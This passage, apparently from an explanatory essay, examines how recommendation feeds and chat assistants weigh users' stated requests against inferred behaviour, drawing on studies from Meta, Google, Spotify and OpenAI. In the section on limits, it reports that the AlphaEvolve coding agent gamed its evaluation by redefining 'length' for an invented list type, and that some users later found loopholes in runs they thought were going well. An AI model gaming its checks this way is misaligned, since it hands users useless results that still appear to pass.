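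Carroll and colleagues found that adding raw scores worked worse than adding ranks, so they ranked all the films by engagement and by fit to the request, then combined the two positions. They suspect the raw scores caused trouble because the two sets were spread very differently between 0 and 1. If nearly all the engagement scores fell between 0.01 and 0.05, for example, even a small difference in fit would outweigh them. Ranking puts both sets on the same scale but discards the size of the gaps between films. Tom's two videos each come first in one ranking, so the lesson wins only if the request has more weight than engagement, whether the comedy's lead in engagement is large or tiny.

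To test how far requests could steer the system, Carroll and colleagues picked pairs of MovieLens users and tried to turn one person's recommendations into the other's. A language model played the user, comparing the two lists and refining its request in up to three rounds. Filters for genre and decade alone closed most of the gap between distant lists. Adding typed requests cut the remaining distance by about 30% for the most similar pairs and by up to about 45% for more distant ones. Because the simulated user could see its target list and a real user can't, these figures measure how far the system can be steered.

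In the test with 19 Letterboxd users, each person spent eight minutes with filters alone and eight with filters and typed requests, then rated both versions from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
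| Share of films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Share of films already watched | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" could easily be due to chance. The other differences are encouraging, but the participants were film enthusiasts, some recruited through the researchers' connections, and marking a film "Interested" doesn't mean someone will watch it.

The test also used a weight of 0.995. If that was the request's share of a total of 1, as is usual when interpolating between two rankings, one place in the request ranking counted as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. In that case, participants were trying something close to precedence, with engagement mainly affecting the order of films that fitted the request about equally well. The study provides little evidence about weights nearer the middle, where both rankings would substantially affect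 the feed.

### Updating on both kinds of evidence

A weighted sum compares videos without estimating what Tom wants. Probabilistic updating assigns a probability to each possible goal and revises those probabilities whenever he says or does something.

To do this, the app needs a model of how goals lead to choices. A common one is the *noisy-choice model*, in which people usually pick what is best for their goal but sometimes don't. The chance of picking option c from a set of options is:

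P(c) = exp(β × u(c)) / Σ exp(β × u(c′))

Here u(c) is how much option c is worth to the person, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. β (beta) measures how deliberate the choice is. When β is 0 the person picks at random, and when it is very large they almost always pick the best option.

Suppose Tom wants either to learn Spanish or to relax, and the app starts by treating these as equally likely. A comedy clip is worth 1 to him if he wants to relax and 0 if he wants to learn, and a lesson is the reverse. Each comedy he picks multiplies the odds that he wants to relax by e^β, and each lesson divides them by e^β, so four comedies and one lesson multiply the odds by e^(3β). Suppose Tom also typed "help me learn Spanish", and that a learner is nine times as likely to type this as someone who wants to relax. The sentence then divides the odds by 9.

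| How the app reads his picks | Odds of relaxing from picks alone | Odds after counting the sentence | Probability he wants to relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly deliberate (β = 1) | 20.1 to 1 | 2.23 to 1 | 0.69 |
| Noisy (β = 0.3) | 2.46 to 1 | 0.27 to 1 | 0.21 |

The app infers that Tom probably wants to relax if it treats his taps as fairly reliable evidence of what he wants, and that he probably wants to learn if it doesn't. The inference changes at a β of about 0.73. Tom has said and done the same things in both rows, which differ only in the designers' assumption about how people tap. Watching him for longer can't settle the question, for the same reasons that limit any inference from behaviour alone.

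More data can make the inference worse. If Tom keeps this up for ten weeks, he will have picked 40 comedies and 10 lessons. Even with a β of 0.3, the odds that he wants to relax rise to about 900 to 1, and his statement hardly affects the result. Those odds would be right if each tap were independent evidence of what he wants. But if he opens the app every evening when he is tired, the fifty taps are closer to one piece of evidence repeated fifty times.

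The method does have an advantage over precedence, because it lets the app take uncertainty about the user's goal into account. Suppose a comedy in simple Spanish, with subtitles, is worth 0.8 to Tom whichever goal he has. The ordinary comedy is worth 0.69 on average in the first row of the table, and the lesson is worth 0.79 in the second, so the Spanish comedy is the best choice in both. Under precedence, the app would already have settled on one goal, so it wouldn't need to search for an option that suits both.

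### What a choice or a sentence is evidence of

The nine-to-one figure for Tom's sentence was made up. Two papers on robots offer more principled ways to work out how much a statement or an action reveals about a goal.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the noisy-choice model to almost anything a person does around a robot. To interpret an act, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done and how it would have behaved in response to each option. Even a command such as switching the robot off can be read as a choice, because the person could have let it carry on. Switching it off shows that the person prefers the robot stopping to it finishing what it was doing.

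The result depends heavily on the set of alternatives, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose that on two of Tom's four comedy evenings the app had no lesson on the screen. Anyone would have picked comedy then, so those two picks aren't evidence about his goal. That leaves two comedies and one lesson. Even at a β of 1, the probability that he wants to relax falls from 0.69 to 0.23, nearly as large a change as lowering β produced. An app can't make this correction if it records what people tapped but not what else was on offer.

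The same reasoning applies to sentences. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still. It can rule out that reading by considering what else the person might have said, since someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Likewise, Tom could have typed "only Spanish lessons" if he had wanted nothing else, so his actual words are weak support for removing all comedy from his feed.

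Jeon and colleagues give each kind of evidence its own β and multiply the resulting probabilities. If he chooses between typing a sentence about learning and one about relaxing, and these are worth 1 or 0 to him in the same way as the videos, nine-to-one odds correspond to a β of about 2.2. As this β grows, the sentence comes closer to ruling out every goal that conflicts with it. Precedence is the limiting case, so a designer who chooses it in effect assumes that people never type a request they don't mean.

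Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer the goal less accurately than a designer could have written it by hand. Their method also assumes that each act is independent once the goal is known, which is a strong assumption, as Tom's tired evenings show.

The older paper, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), deals with statements that seem complete but aren't. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to meet only dirt paths and grass, so she rewards speed and penalises grass. The robot meets lava, which her function doesn't cover, and if it follows the function literally, it may drive straight in.

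The paper's proposal, *inverse reward design*, is to treat the written formula as evidence about what Alice wants, and to read it in the setting she had in mind. The central assumption is that she was likely to write a given formula to the extent that it would produce good behaviour in that setting:

P(written formula | true goal, expected setting) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces there)

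The robot then works backwards from the formula to the goals that could have led her to write it. The expected setting had no lava, so a goal that forbids lava and a goal that ignores it would have produced equally good behaviour there, and the formula is not evidence for one over the other. The robot treats both as possible and goes round the lava, because that route does well even under the least favourable of the likely goals.

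Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the formula literally, even when they had no label for lava and worked from raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when a separate program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. That program sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The robot using inverse reward design had a harder inference to make because it had to find a goal that matched behaviour planned on the sorted map and work out how uncertain that goal was.

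Tom's request has the same kind of gap. Suppose he typed it when everything Spanish in the app was a lesson, and the app later adds Spanish football commentary. Football now matches the word "Spanish", but he would have typed the same sentence whether or not he thought football would help him learn. His request therefore gives the app no reason to fill his feed with football, but it doesn't show that he would dislike it either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious robot avoids an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect follow-up questions to fix this.

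People also state different goals in different circumstances. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets a designer write a separate formula for each setting, then treats all of them as independent evidence about one underlying goal. An app could do the same with "Spanish on the train" and "something funny on Fridays", instead of replacing the older request with the newer one. This works only if a single goal lies behind both requests, so it would go wrong if Tom's daughter had typed the second one.

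### The statement as a limit

A designer can also let behaviour decide everything except what the user has ruled out. For the gambler, the app removes betting clips before ranking, then chooses among the rest based on his viewing as usual. Users can also restrict the inference itself, for example by telling an app not to guess their interests from their health searches. Under a precedence rule, the app could still make the guess, then overrule it if the user objected.

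In *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects*, the usability specialist Nielsen argues that AI tools should have visible "locks" that let users specify what an agent may change. For instance, a user could let an agent change how it searches for a solution but not how the results are scored.

His argument builds on a study of a system that already has one such lock. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is a coding agent that writes a program, scores it, and keeps altering the most promising versions, often for days. The user supplies the evaluation function that scores the programs, and AlphaEvolve can't modify it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. One of them found that it had left the evaluation function alone but had invented a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant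 for it, which made the result useless to him.

Feeds can fail in the same way, though the workaround is much simpler. An app that removes everything labelled "betting" may still show the gambler clips of poker champions, because he taps on those most among the clips that remain. If the designers widen the limit to exclude these clips, they may also remove a programme about recovering from addiction. Combining several limits can also leave nothing to show. When Carroll and colleagues combined genre and decade filters on films, they expected most of the possible combinations to return no films.

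Software has to enforce the limits, because people often don't notice when a product breaks one. In a pilot reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each reviewed three answers from an assistant, and only six noticed that one answer broke a requirement set out in the task.

Limits suit refusals and other requests where coming close is not enough. They are a poor fit for a wish like Tom's, because treating "help me learn Spanish" as a ban on everything else would go beyond what he asked.

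### Asking

The remaining option is to ask the user. Questions interrupt people, so designers need a rule for when asking is worthwhile. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes one for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to add meetings to their calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help with scheduling, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on which had the highest expected value.

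Suppose that acting on the right goal is worth 1 to Tom, acting on the wrong one is worth −2, and being asked is worth 0.6. (Horvitz put such values on a scale from 0 to 1, but stretching the scale doesn't affect the decision.) If p is the probability that the app's best guess is right, the value of acting on it is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

This exceeds 0.6 only when p is above about 0.87. In the Spanish example, the app is 69% sure that Tom wants to relax if it treats his picks as fairly deliberate, and 79% sure that he wants to learn if it treats them as noisy. Both figures are below that threshold, so the app asks under either assumption about β, even though the assumption changed its answer when it had to choose.

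LookOut used two probability thresholds. Below the lower one it left the user alone, between the two it asked, and above the higher one it opened the calendar. The thresholds depend on values that change with circumstances. An unwanted interruption is worse when someone is concentrating, and failing to help is worse when they are in a hurry. Users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

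Horvitz also found that people wanted to read a message before LookOut offered to act on it, and that they took longer to read longer messages. LookOut therefore waited longer before making an offer on a long message. If the user didn't respond to the offer, LookOut made a small apologetic gesture and disappeared.

The time at which a video app asks Tom about his preferences also matters, because he may answer differently at eleven at night than over breakfast. If the app asks only when he opens it in the evening, his answer may just repeat the preference that his taps already show when he is tired.

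Designers of AI assistants tend to regard asking users questions as good in itself. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how well assistants support their users' control, gives credit for asking about missing information instead of guessing, and deducts 4 points out of 10 when the questions miss the most important gap. A separate issue is how many questions people will tolerate. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), developers trained an assistant with an impatient simulated user, then tested it on real people who could stop answering at any time.

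Zheng and colleagues found a less obvious drawback. They gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing earbuds or arranging a group dinner. Half received an answer straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone got one sound answer and two that each broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who needed a new door lock within a week might be asked whether they wanted to fit it themselves. A faulty answer could match that preference but miss the deadline.

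People whom the assistant had questioned were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the task that the assistant had asked about. Being asked about a part seems to have reassured them about it, even though the question had no bearing on whether the requirement was met.

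Some of this may come from the assistant's answers rather than its questions, because it used people's replies to tailor those answers, and a better-fitting answer may deserve less scrutiny. The tasks were also invented, so nobody had to use a lock that didn't suit them. Still, anyone who fills in Horvitz's values from satisfaction surveys would overestimate the benefit of asking, and their system would ask too often. It would help if the assistant showed how its answer met each requirement.

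### Guessing first and letting the user correct

Sometimes it is easier to react to a wrong guess than to answer a question. Most of the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues worked this way with AlphaEvolve. They typed a brief, rough description of a problem, expecting to revise it, and an assistant turned it into a full experiment with a starting program and an evaluation function. One kept the planning short because it was "easier to see what it guessed and then try and correct it." Others pasted in long, careful descriptions.

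This was sensible because the interface limited the time and computation lost to a wrong guess. A full run could take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so the designers added a short local test that let users see the scores and a picture of the result before starting one. A second program checked the setup for known loopholes. The participants created more than 2,300 experiments, and a typical pattern was several short runs followed by a long one.

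In Horvitz's calculation, making a bad guess easier to correct can change whether the app should act or ask. Suppose Tom can fix a bad guess with one tap, so that acting wrongly is worth −0.2 to him instead of −2. Acting is then worth 1.2p − 0.2, which beats asking when p is above 0.67. The app now acts in both versions of the Spanish example, showing him comedy if it treats his picks as deliberate and lessons if it treats them as noisy. The assumption about β therefore matters again, and Tom has to correct the app when it guesses wrong.

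LookOut kept that work small by opening the calendar at the right week when it couldn't identify the day a message referred to, and letting the user pick the day. Even a wrong guess usually put users close to the date they wanted.

Bäuerle and colleagues had no group that answered questions first, so their study can't show that guessing is better. Its participants were also unusually likely to notice mistakes, because they were experts who had chosen the problem and wanted a correct answer enough to look for flaws. Even so, some thought a run was going well and later discovered that AlphaEvolve had found a loophole.

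A person scrolling through a feed is in a much weaker position to correct a guess. The app shows Tom more comedy without showing him its guess that he wants to relax, and he may never connect the comedy with anything he did. If the app then treats his silence as agreement, guessing first is no different from ignoring his request. The approach works only if the app makes its guess clear to people and they care enough to correct it. Even then, it is the wrong approach for the gambler, because a betting clip has already harmed him by the time he can object.

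### Whether a stated goal should lapse

Every rule above has to account for a statement's age, because none works well if the app treats a sentence from last year like one from this morning. Old statements cause the most trouble under precedence, where a request continues to outrank all later behaviour even after the person has forgotten it.

Updating can give a statement less weight as it ages. Suppose Tom's sentence makes the app 90% sure that he wants to learn, and that in any month there is a 5% chance that his goal has switched from learning to relaxing or back. After a year without further evidence, the app should be only about 61% sure that he wants to learn. If he then picks four comedies and one lesson in a week, and the app treats his taps as noisy evidence, the probability that he wants to relax rises to 61%. The same week of viewing would have put it at only 21% when the sentence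 was fresh, and the age of the statement accounts for the whole difference.

But one rate of fading can't suit every goal. Someone who wants to read Italian by next summer has said when the goal ends. "Need something short" probably lasts an evening. "Never recommend me war movies" has no natural end. Carroll and colleagues trained CTRL-Rec on both passing and lasting requests, and on requests from people whose tastes had changed, so a system can learn that some requests last longer than others. But their test with real users lasted only a few minutes per version, far too short to show how long anyone would want a lasting request to hold.

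Goals also change for reasons unrelated to the date. The mathematicians kept revising theirs because they saw from early results what they had failed to specify. Nielsen adds that during a run of several days, a person's thinking may move on before the answer arrives, which he calls "intent decay". He suggests saving a record of what the user wanted at the start, so that they can compare it with what they want by the end. For a coding agent on a long job, it is probably better to check the goal at the end of a stage than after any fixed number of hours.

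The strongest argument for making requests expire is that people rarely remove old ones. But some people make a request so that they won't have to repeat it, which is the strongest argument against expiry. If the gambler's refusal lapsed after six months, the app would start showing him betting clips again even though he hadn't changed his mind, and quite possibly at a bad time. Tapping on betting clips shouldn't make the refusal expire sooner either, since he expected to do that when he made it.

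It therefore seems reasonable to treat refusals and wishes differently. A refusal should stand until the person withdraws it, because keeping one too long usually does less harm than dropping it too soon. The app can gradually give a wish less weight, but it shouldn't drop the wish without telling the person. When Tom has gone a few months without using the Spanish lessons he asked for, the app can ask whether he still wants them. If he doesn't reply, it can stop giving them a regular place in his feed and offer one only now and then.

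## How recommendation feeds combine the two

Instagram uses several of these rules together. On the Your Algorithm screen, users can ask for more or less of a topic, remove it or type a new one. Instagram gives these edits precedence when it stores them, combines them with predicted engagement when it ranks videos, and uses removed topics to limit what may appear.

Instagram launched the screen in the United States on 10 December 2025, at first only for Reels, its short videos (*Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). It extended the screen to the Explore page on 15 April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June, and a change made in one place now applies in all three. TikTok already had a similar control over topics when Instagram's launched, according to Engadget's *Instagram will let you control which topics its algorithm recommends*.

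Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, thinks people need such a control because choosing whom to follow no longer lets them shape what they see. In an essay quoted in Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026), he wrote that this "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over the feed. Your Algorithm doesn't restore that influence, since users can't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026).

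Guo and colleagues describe the system in detail in their CLEAR paper (October 2026). For example, a user called Ruth might finish six videos about marathon running and then type "pottery".

### From viewing to an inferred interest

Meta's software builds a list of Ruth's interests in the background from a limited sample of her recent activity. It picks the sample to cover many topics, so a weekend of football clips shouldn't crowd out the running videos. It groups related actions and passes them to a small language model, which proposes phrases such as "marathon training". When Ruth does something new, the system updates the existing list instead of rebuilding it from her whole history.

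A language model can easily write a plausible phrase that the person's history barely supports. The next step, *grounding*, searches Ruth's history for actions that support each phrase. One search compares the phrase with what the videos are about, and the other relies on which videos the same people tend to engage with. If the two searches together find fewer than three supporting actions, the system drops the phrase.

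Grounding also helps the system find duplicates. If "marathon training" and "long-distance running" are based on the same six videos, they are duplicates for Ruth, though they might be separate interests for someone else. The system applies Meta's content rules and ranks the remaining interests, taking into account what Ruth did and how recently. She sees only some of these interests, but the others can still affect her recommendations. So can the recommender's numerical record of her behaviour, which the screen doesn't show.

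To choose how much support to require, Meta compared the surviving interests with a reference profile written by a language model. *Precision* is the share of surviving interests that match the reference profile, and *recall* is the share of interests in the reference profile that survive.

| Supporting actions required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% |
| At least one | 74.5% | 41.5% |
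| At least three | 77.4% | 28.7% |

Meta chose a threshold of three actions. Raising it from one to three increased precision by 2.9 points and lowered recall by 12.8, which is a poor trade unless wrong entries bother people much more than missing ones. Ruth can reject a wrong entry, but she may never notice that one is missing, and the recommender can keep acting on the underlying behaviour after the entry is gone. The figures also measure agreement with a language model's assessment of each user, which may differ from the user's own.

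Guo and colleagues also had a language model check the individual links between actions and interests, and it judged 77.2% of them sound. The links covered 54.4% of the actions in people's histories, so nearly half of the actions supported none of the interests that the system kept.

### From a typed interest to a video

When Ruth types "pottery", the system standardises her wording, applies the same content rules, and shows an error message if it refuses the request. It doesn't require supporting history, because someone who wants to take up pottery may never have watched a video about it. It gives the request precedence by storing it separately from the model's inferences, which can expire when the evidence for them fades.

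The system then has to find pottery videos. It searches for the word "pottery" and for variants suited to Ruth's profile, and it looks for videos whose embeddings are close to that of "pottery". For running, it can also start from the six videos Ruth watched and look for others that are close to them and also about running. If it didn't require the videos to be about running, it might return cookery videos, if the people who watch running videos also watch a lot of cookery. The system can use this method for pottery too once Ruth has watched some pottery videos.

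The temporary boost and reserved positions then help these videos into her feed, but boosting every one could fill it with pottery. The system therefore keeps a running count of how much pottery she has seen lately, including any the ordinary recommender found. It promotes pottery less when the count is high and fetches more as the count falls. In a six-day randomised test, Meta compared a version with this real-time count and recalibrated limits against an older version that counted once a day. The newer version lowered Meta's measure of flooding by 15.4%.

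Guo and colleagues expect the ordinary recommender to learn from Ruth's reactions and gradually take over supplying her videos. The woman who asked for opera but never watches any keeps her request on the list. After an initial period, however, the system fetches videos in advance only for interests whose recent views exceed a threshold. If, as seems likely, these are views of videos on the topic, her behaviour could gradually reduce the opera she gets even though her request formally takes precedence. Guo and colleagues don't describe any message informing her of this.

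### How accurate the list is

Meta asked 393 users to rate the 7,261 entries on their own interest lists, about 18 each. The users rated about 88.5% of the entries as accurate and rejected roughly 835. Of the rejected entries, 41% reflected viewing without personal interest, which is nearly 5% of all entries displayed.

Grounding can confirm that Ruth watched six running videos, but it can't catch a mistake about why she watched them. She may have watched them because her brother was in the race, and finding a seventh wouldn't help. Only Ruth can correct the entry, so it makes sense to show it to her.

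The 88.5% figure doesn't account for missing interests, because people rated only what was on the screen. It may also be a little high, since most people would accept a broad label such as "comedy". Guo and colleagues don't say how they chose the 393 users.

A separate benchmark did count missing interests. Users confirmed or rejected proposed interests and added any that were missing, and Meta compared the resulting lists with the first ten interests from each of three language models. About 81% of the ten from Meta's current model were right, but they covered only 29% of the interests on the users' lists. Meta's previous model did much worse, with 57% right and 13% covered. Low coverage is partly unavoidable, because ten entries can't cover someone with thirty interests.

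Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the current model on the first ten (80% and 26%) and did clearly better when Meta scored the whole list. It also cost about 216 times as much to run, which is a large difference for a service that has to do this for every user.

### Whether an edit changes the feed

On the day they added new interests, users who went on to watch more than ten videos received at least one matching video for an average of 79.6% of those interests. This measure is easy to satisfy, because a single pottery video is enough for a user who added pottery. The system also determines which videos count as matches. A separate model rated 87.2% of a sample of these matches as on topic, so some of the apparent successes were probably videos about something else.

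A person who asks for pottery videos might have been shown one anyway. To measure how much the request contributed, Meta randomly assigned users to the complete system or to one of four reduced versions, each missing one more part than the one before.

| Part removed, in order | Further loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Ranking boosts for added interests | 8.7 points |
| Reserved positions near the top | 11.1 points |
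| Filters for unwanted or repetitive content | None measurable |
| Candidates fetched for the interest | 13.7 points |
| All parts together | 33.5 points |

With every part removed, about 46% of new interests still got a matching video the same day (79.6 minus 33.5). This figure is rough because the experiment counted deliveries a little more narrowly. The system's response to the request therefore made the difference for about a third of new interests. Because Meta assigned users at random, this is good evidence that typing an interest changes the feed.

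Each part's contribution is less certain because it depends on the order of removal. Meta removed the fetched candidates last, after the boosts and reserved positions. If it had removed them first, the boosts and reserved positions would have had fewer pottery videos to promote, so the loss from removing the candidates might have been larger and the later losses smaller. When Guo and colleagues looked at only the first 16 videos after an edit, the three parts that mattered each contributed 12 to 13 points.

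Removing an interest matters more to the man who has given up gambling. Meta's usual filter groups similar videos and removes the groups that match a rejected interest. In another randomised experiment, Meta also ranked ordinary recommendations lower if they resembled something the user had rejected. Rejected interests were 11.8% less likely to reappear on the same day, and 24% less likely after 28 days.

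Those are relative reductions, and Guo and colleagues don't give the underlying rates. If 50 in every 100 rejected interests had been reappearing on the same day, the change would reduce that to about 44; if 10 had, it would be about 9. Both groups in the experiment had the usual filter and only one had the addition, so the experiment didn't measure how well the filter itself works, which the gambler would want to know first.

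### Liked more and watched for less time

People have mixed reactions to the videos they request. Guo and colleagues studied users who had added at least one interest. They compared the videos that matched those interests with other recommendations to the same users, and with videos that people reached through Instagram's search.

| Measure | Compared with other recommendations | Compared with search results |
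|---|---|---|
| Like rate | 11.55% against 9.90% | 1.9 times as high |
| Positive taps on content controls per negative tap | 6.44 against 2.95 | Not reported |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points more often | 8.4 points less often |
| Viewing time per video | 10% less | 26% more |

The first comparison resembles the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, in which people chose the "ideal" article less often but felt better off for having read it. Perhaps Ruth is pleased to see a pottery video and likes it, but is too tired to finish it.

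But Meta didn't randomise this comparison, and the two groups of videos may differ in other ways. The matching videos may be shorter. Some will be in reserved positions that their predicted engagement would not have given them. Someone who has just typed "pottery" may also tap "like" to teach the system, whatever they think of the video. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that asking for a topic makes people like videos more or watch them for less time.

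The comparison with search is even weaker, because people use search differently. Someone looking for a particular video may open several and abandon each within seconds.

A company deciding how strongly to promote requested videos has a reason to show more of them if it judges them by likes, and fewer if it judges them by viewing time.

### What Meta has not measured

Guo and colleagues don't report how many people open Your Algorithm or edit anything on it. Social Media Today predicted that people wouldn't use it and argued that Meta was counting on this, since automatic recommendations drive its growth in engagement. The low use of older controls makes the prediction plausible but doesn't confirm it. Instagram has kept adding ways to state a goal and was testing more by the end of June, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Tests 'Real Time' Algorithm Customization* (2026).

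The paper also doesn't compare people who had the screen with people who didn't. Such an experiment could show whether the screen makes people more satisfied or changes how long they spend on Instagram. Meta's experiments mostly measured whether videos arrived. Meta didn't ask users in any of them whether they had noticed a change after an edit, or whether it was the change they wanted. All the figures come from Meta, and outsiders can't check the data behind them.

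### A profile built from what users say

Another group at Meta came closer to the missing experiment. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts each user's profile with what the user tells it. People can type or choose topics on a settings page, talk to Meta's AI assistant, or tap short reasons that a language model writes for the post they are viewing. Under a post about a footballer's transfer, for instance, the choices might include "less transfer gossip" and "less football". These choices reduce the guesswork about how broadly a user means "not interested".

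The profile soon contains more than the user's own statements. The system merges similar requests, strengthens repeated ones, removes contradictions and adds related interests. Someone who asks for more cooking might end up with baking in their profile, which the system inferred from their request.

Before the system shows the feed, a small language model reads the profile and scores all the candidate posts together. The system discards any that score too low, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of this score and predicted engagement.

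Meta's ordinary prediction models would be a poor substitute for the language model here because they barely distinguished posts that matched a user's stated wishes from posts that didn't. Xu and colleagues compared the models' predictions of whether a user would tap "Show less" on each kind of post. At the 90th percentile, the predictions were 0.208 for matching posts and 0.199 for the others.

The language model does better but still makes mistakes. On 1,029 examples labelled by people, about 76% of the posts it called matches were matches, and it found about 75% of the true matches. Its overall accuracy was high, at 95.8%, mostly because matches were rare in the sample.

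Xu and colleagues then ran a randomised test over several months on adults in the United States and Canada. One group got the new buttons and the full system, while another got only the buttons. The table shows changes relative to the ordinary feed.

| Measure | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74% |
| Uptake of new interests | −0.029% | +0.16% |

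The changes in the first column could easily be due to chance, while those in the second were statistically significant. People used the buttons in both groups and preferred them to fixed choices such as "spam", but their feeds improved only when the system acted on what they tapped. The buttons-only group also rules out the possibility that dislikes fell simply because people had found somewhere else to complain.

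The improvements are small, partly because they are averaged over everyone, including the many people who never tapped a button and who, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, mostly get the ordinary feed. The test excluded typed and spoken requests, so it can't show whether a full sentence would have done more than a tap.

### Inferred interests that users cannot edit

Google uses written descriptions of users' interests in a feed but gives users no way to change them. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which runs on a Google video platform with billions of users. A small language model describes groups of videos that a person has watched, then suggests three new but related topics for each group. Grouping the videos first makes the descriptions more specific. One model wrote "bengali tv shows" when given titles in chronological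 order, but named the particular series when the titles were grouped.

Each time the person asks for recommendations, the system randomly picks one described interest and one suggested topic and uses them to fetch extra candidates. The ordinary ranking then decides which of these to show. The person's own statements play only a small part. Before the system describes the person's interests, it removes videos they have reported as a bad experience. Wang and colleagues leave user refinement of the descriptions to future work.

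In a survey, thousands of American users each saw three videos they remembered watching, along with the model's label for them. More than 80% said the label summed up the videos very or extremely closely, while 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. So some people accepted the label as accurate without being strongly interested in the topic, as did many of those who rejected entries on Instagram. The 80% isn't comparable with Meta's 88.5% because Google asked whether the label fitted the videos, while Meta asked whether it fitted the person.

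In a live test of more than 30 days, the system raised watch time by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Wang and colleagues say that most of the gain in satisfied watch time came from less active users. One would expect a written description to help these users most, since the ordinary recommender has little of their behaviour to learn from.

Videos fetched for the suggested topics appeared about 41% less often than videos fetched for described interests, but people who saw them were 13.6% more likely to watch. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the topics uncover interests the ordinary recommender misses, though the ranking may also have let through only the most appealing videos. Google judged the test by viewing and return visits, which don't show whether people found the new topics worth their time.

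### Telling a feed what to ignore

Spotify began with a different kind of statement, letting users say which behaviour shouldn't count. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) lists three situations in which listening is a misleading sign of a user's taste: playing music for a purpose, such as falling asleep; playing it for others, such as children or party guests; and sharing an account. In February 2023 Spotify therefore added a button that keeps a chosen playlist from shaping recommendations. Someone who plays rain sounds every night can exclude that playlist without having to say what music they like.

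Spotify has since let people edit its conclusions about them as well. Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* announced a test version of Taste Profile, a page that shows listeners what the service has inferred about their taste, beginning with paying subscribers in New Zealand. Kumari, in *Spotify will soon let you customise app's music recommendation*, reported in March 2026 that the page can include favourite genres and artists and daily listening patterns. Users can flag mistakes, ask for more or less of something, or say what they want at that moment, and their answers affect what appears on the home page. By 23 September, Taste Profile was open to eligible paying listeners, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026).

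The same month, Spotify added a switch that keeps children's and family music out of a listener's recommendations and yearly summary (Svetlik, 2026, *Now you can stop your kid’s taste in music affecting your Spotify*). This would help a parent whose young child uses their login. But the switch works by type of music, so it can't separate two adults who share an account.

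## How chat assistants and coding agents combine the two

Instagram stores typed interests separately from inferred ones, so ordinary code can give the typed ones precedence. This is harder in a chat assistant, because the language model receives both kinds of evidence together as text. How much each affects the answer depends largely on how the company trained and instructed the model.

### The layers behind an answer

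Leila asks ChatGPT, "Plan my exercise for this week." Four layers of information could affect the answer.

| Layer | Leila's example | Who wrote it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current request | "Plan my exercise for this week" | Leila | This conversation |
| Custom instructions | "Keep answers short" | Leila | Until she changes them |
| Saved memories | "Training for a marathon" | ChatGPT, with or without a request from Leila | Until she deletes them |
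| Synthesised memory | "Recovering from a sprained ankle" | ChatGPT, from several past chats | Until ChatGPT revises it |

Leila asked ChatGPT to remember the marathon. It also remembered an ankle injury, which it had inferred from her question about how long a sprain takes to heal, though she may have been asking about her son.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists further sources, including uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, which vary by plan and country. ChatGPT looks for personal details when they seem likely to help, rather than searching every source for every answer. It can also use these details to word a web search, such as by adding a person's diet to a restaurant search. So even when Leila has deliberately saved a fact, ChatGPT still has to guess whether it's relevant to her current request.

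Custom instructions give ChatGPT users the most direct control. Users on the free and Go plans can write up to 1,500 characters, and those on the other paid plans up to 5,000, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) advises people to put stable preferences there, describe the task in the chat, and avoid saving details that won't matter later. This advice is sensible, but it relies on users to separate lasting goals from passing ones, which is easy to forget during a conversation.

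### Which layer wins

OpenAI specifies which preference takes precedence in only some of the possible conflicts. ChatGPT lets people choose a personality, a ready-made style such as Friendly or Efficient. According to OpenAI's guide to these styles, a saved memory, such as a preference for serious and professional answers, may override the chosen personality. Instructions typed during a conversation can also change the style.

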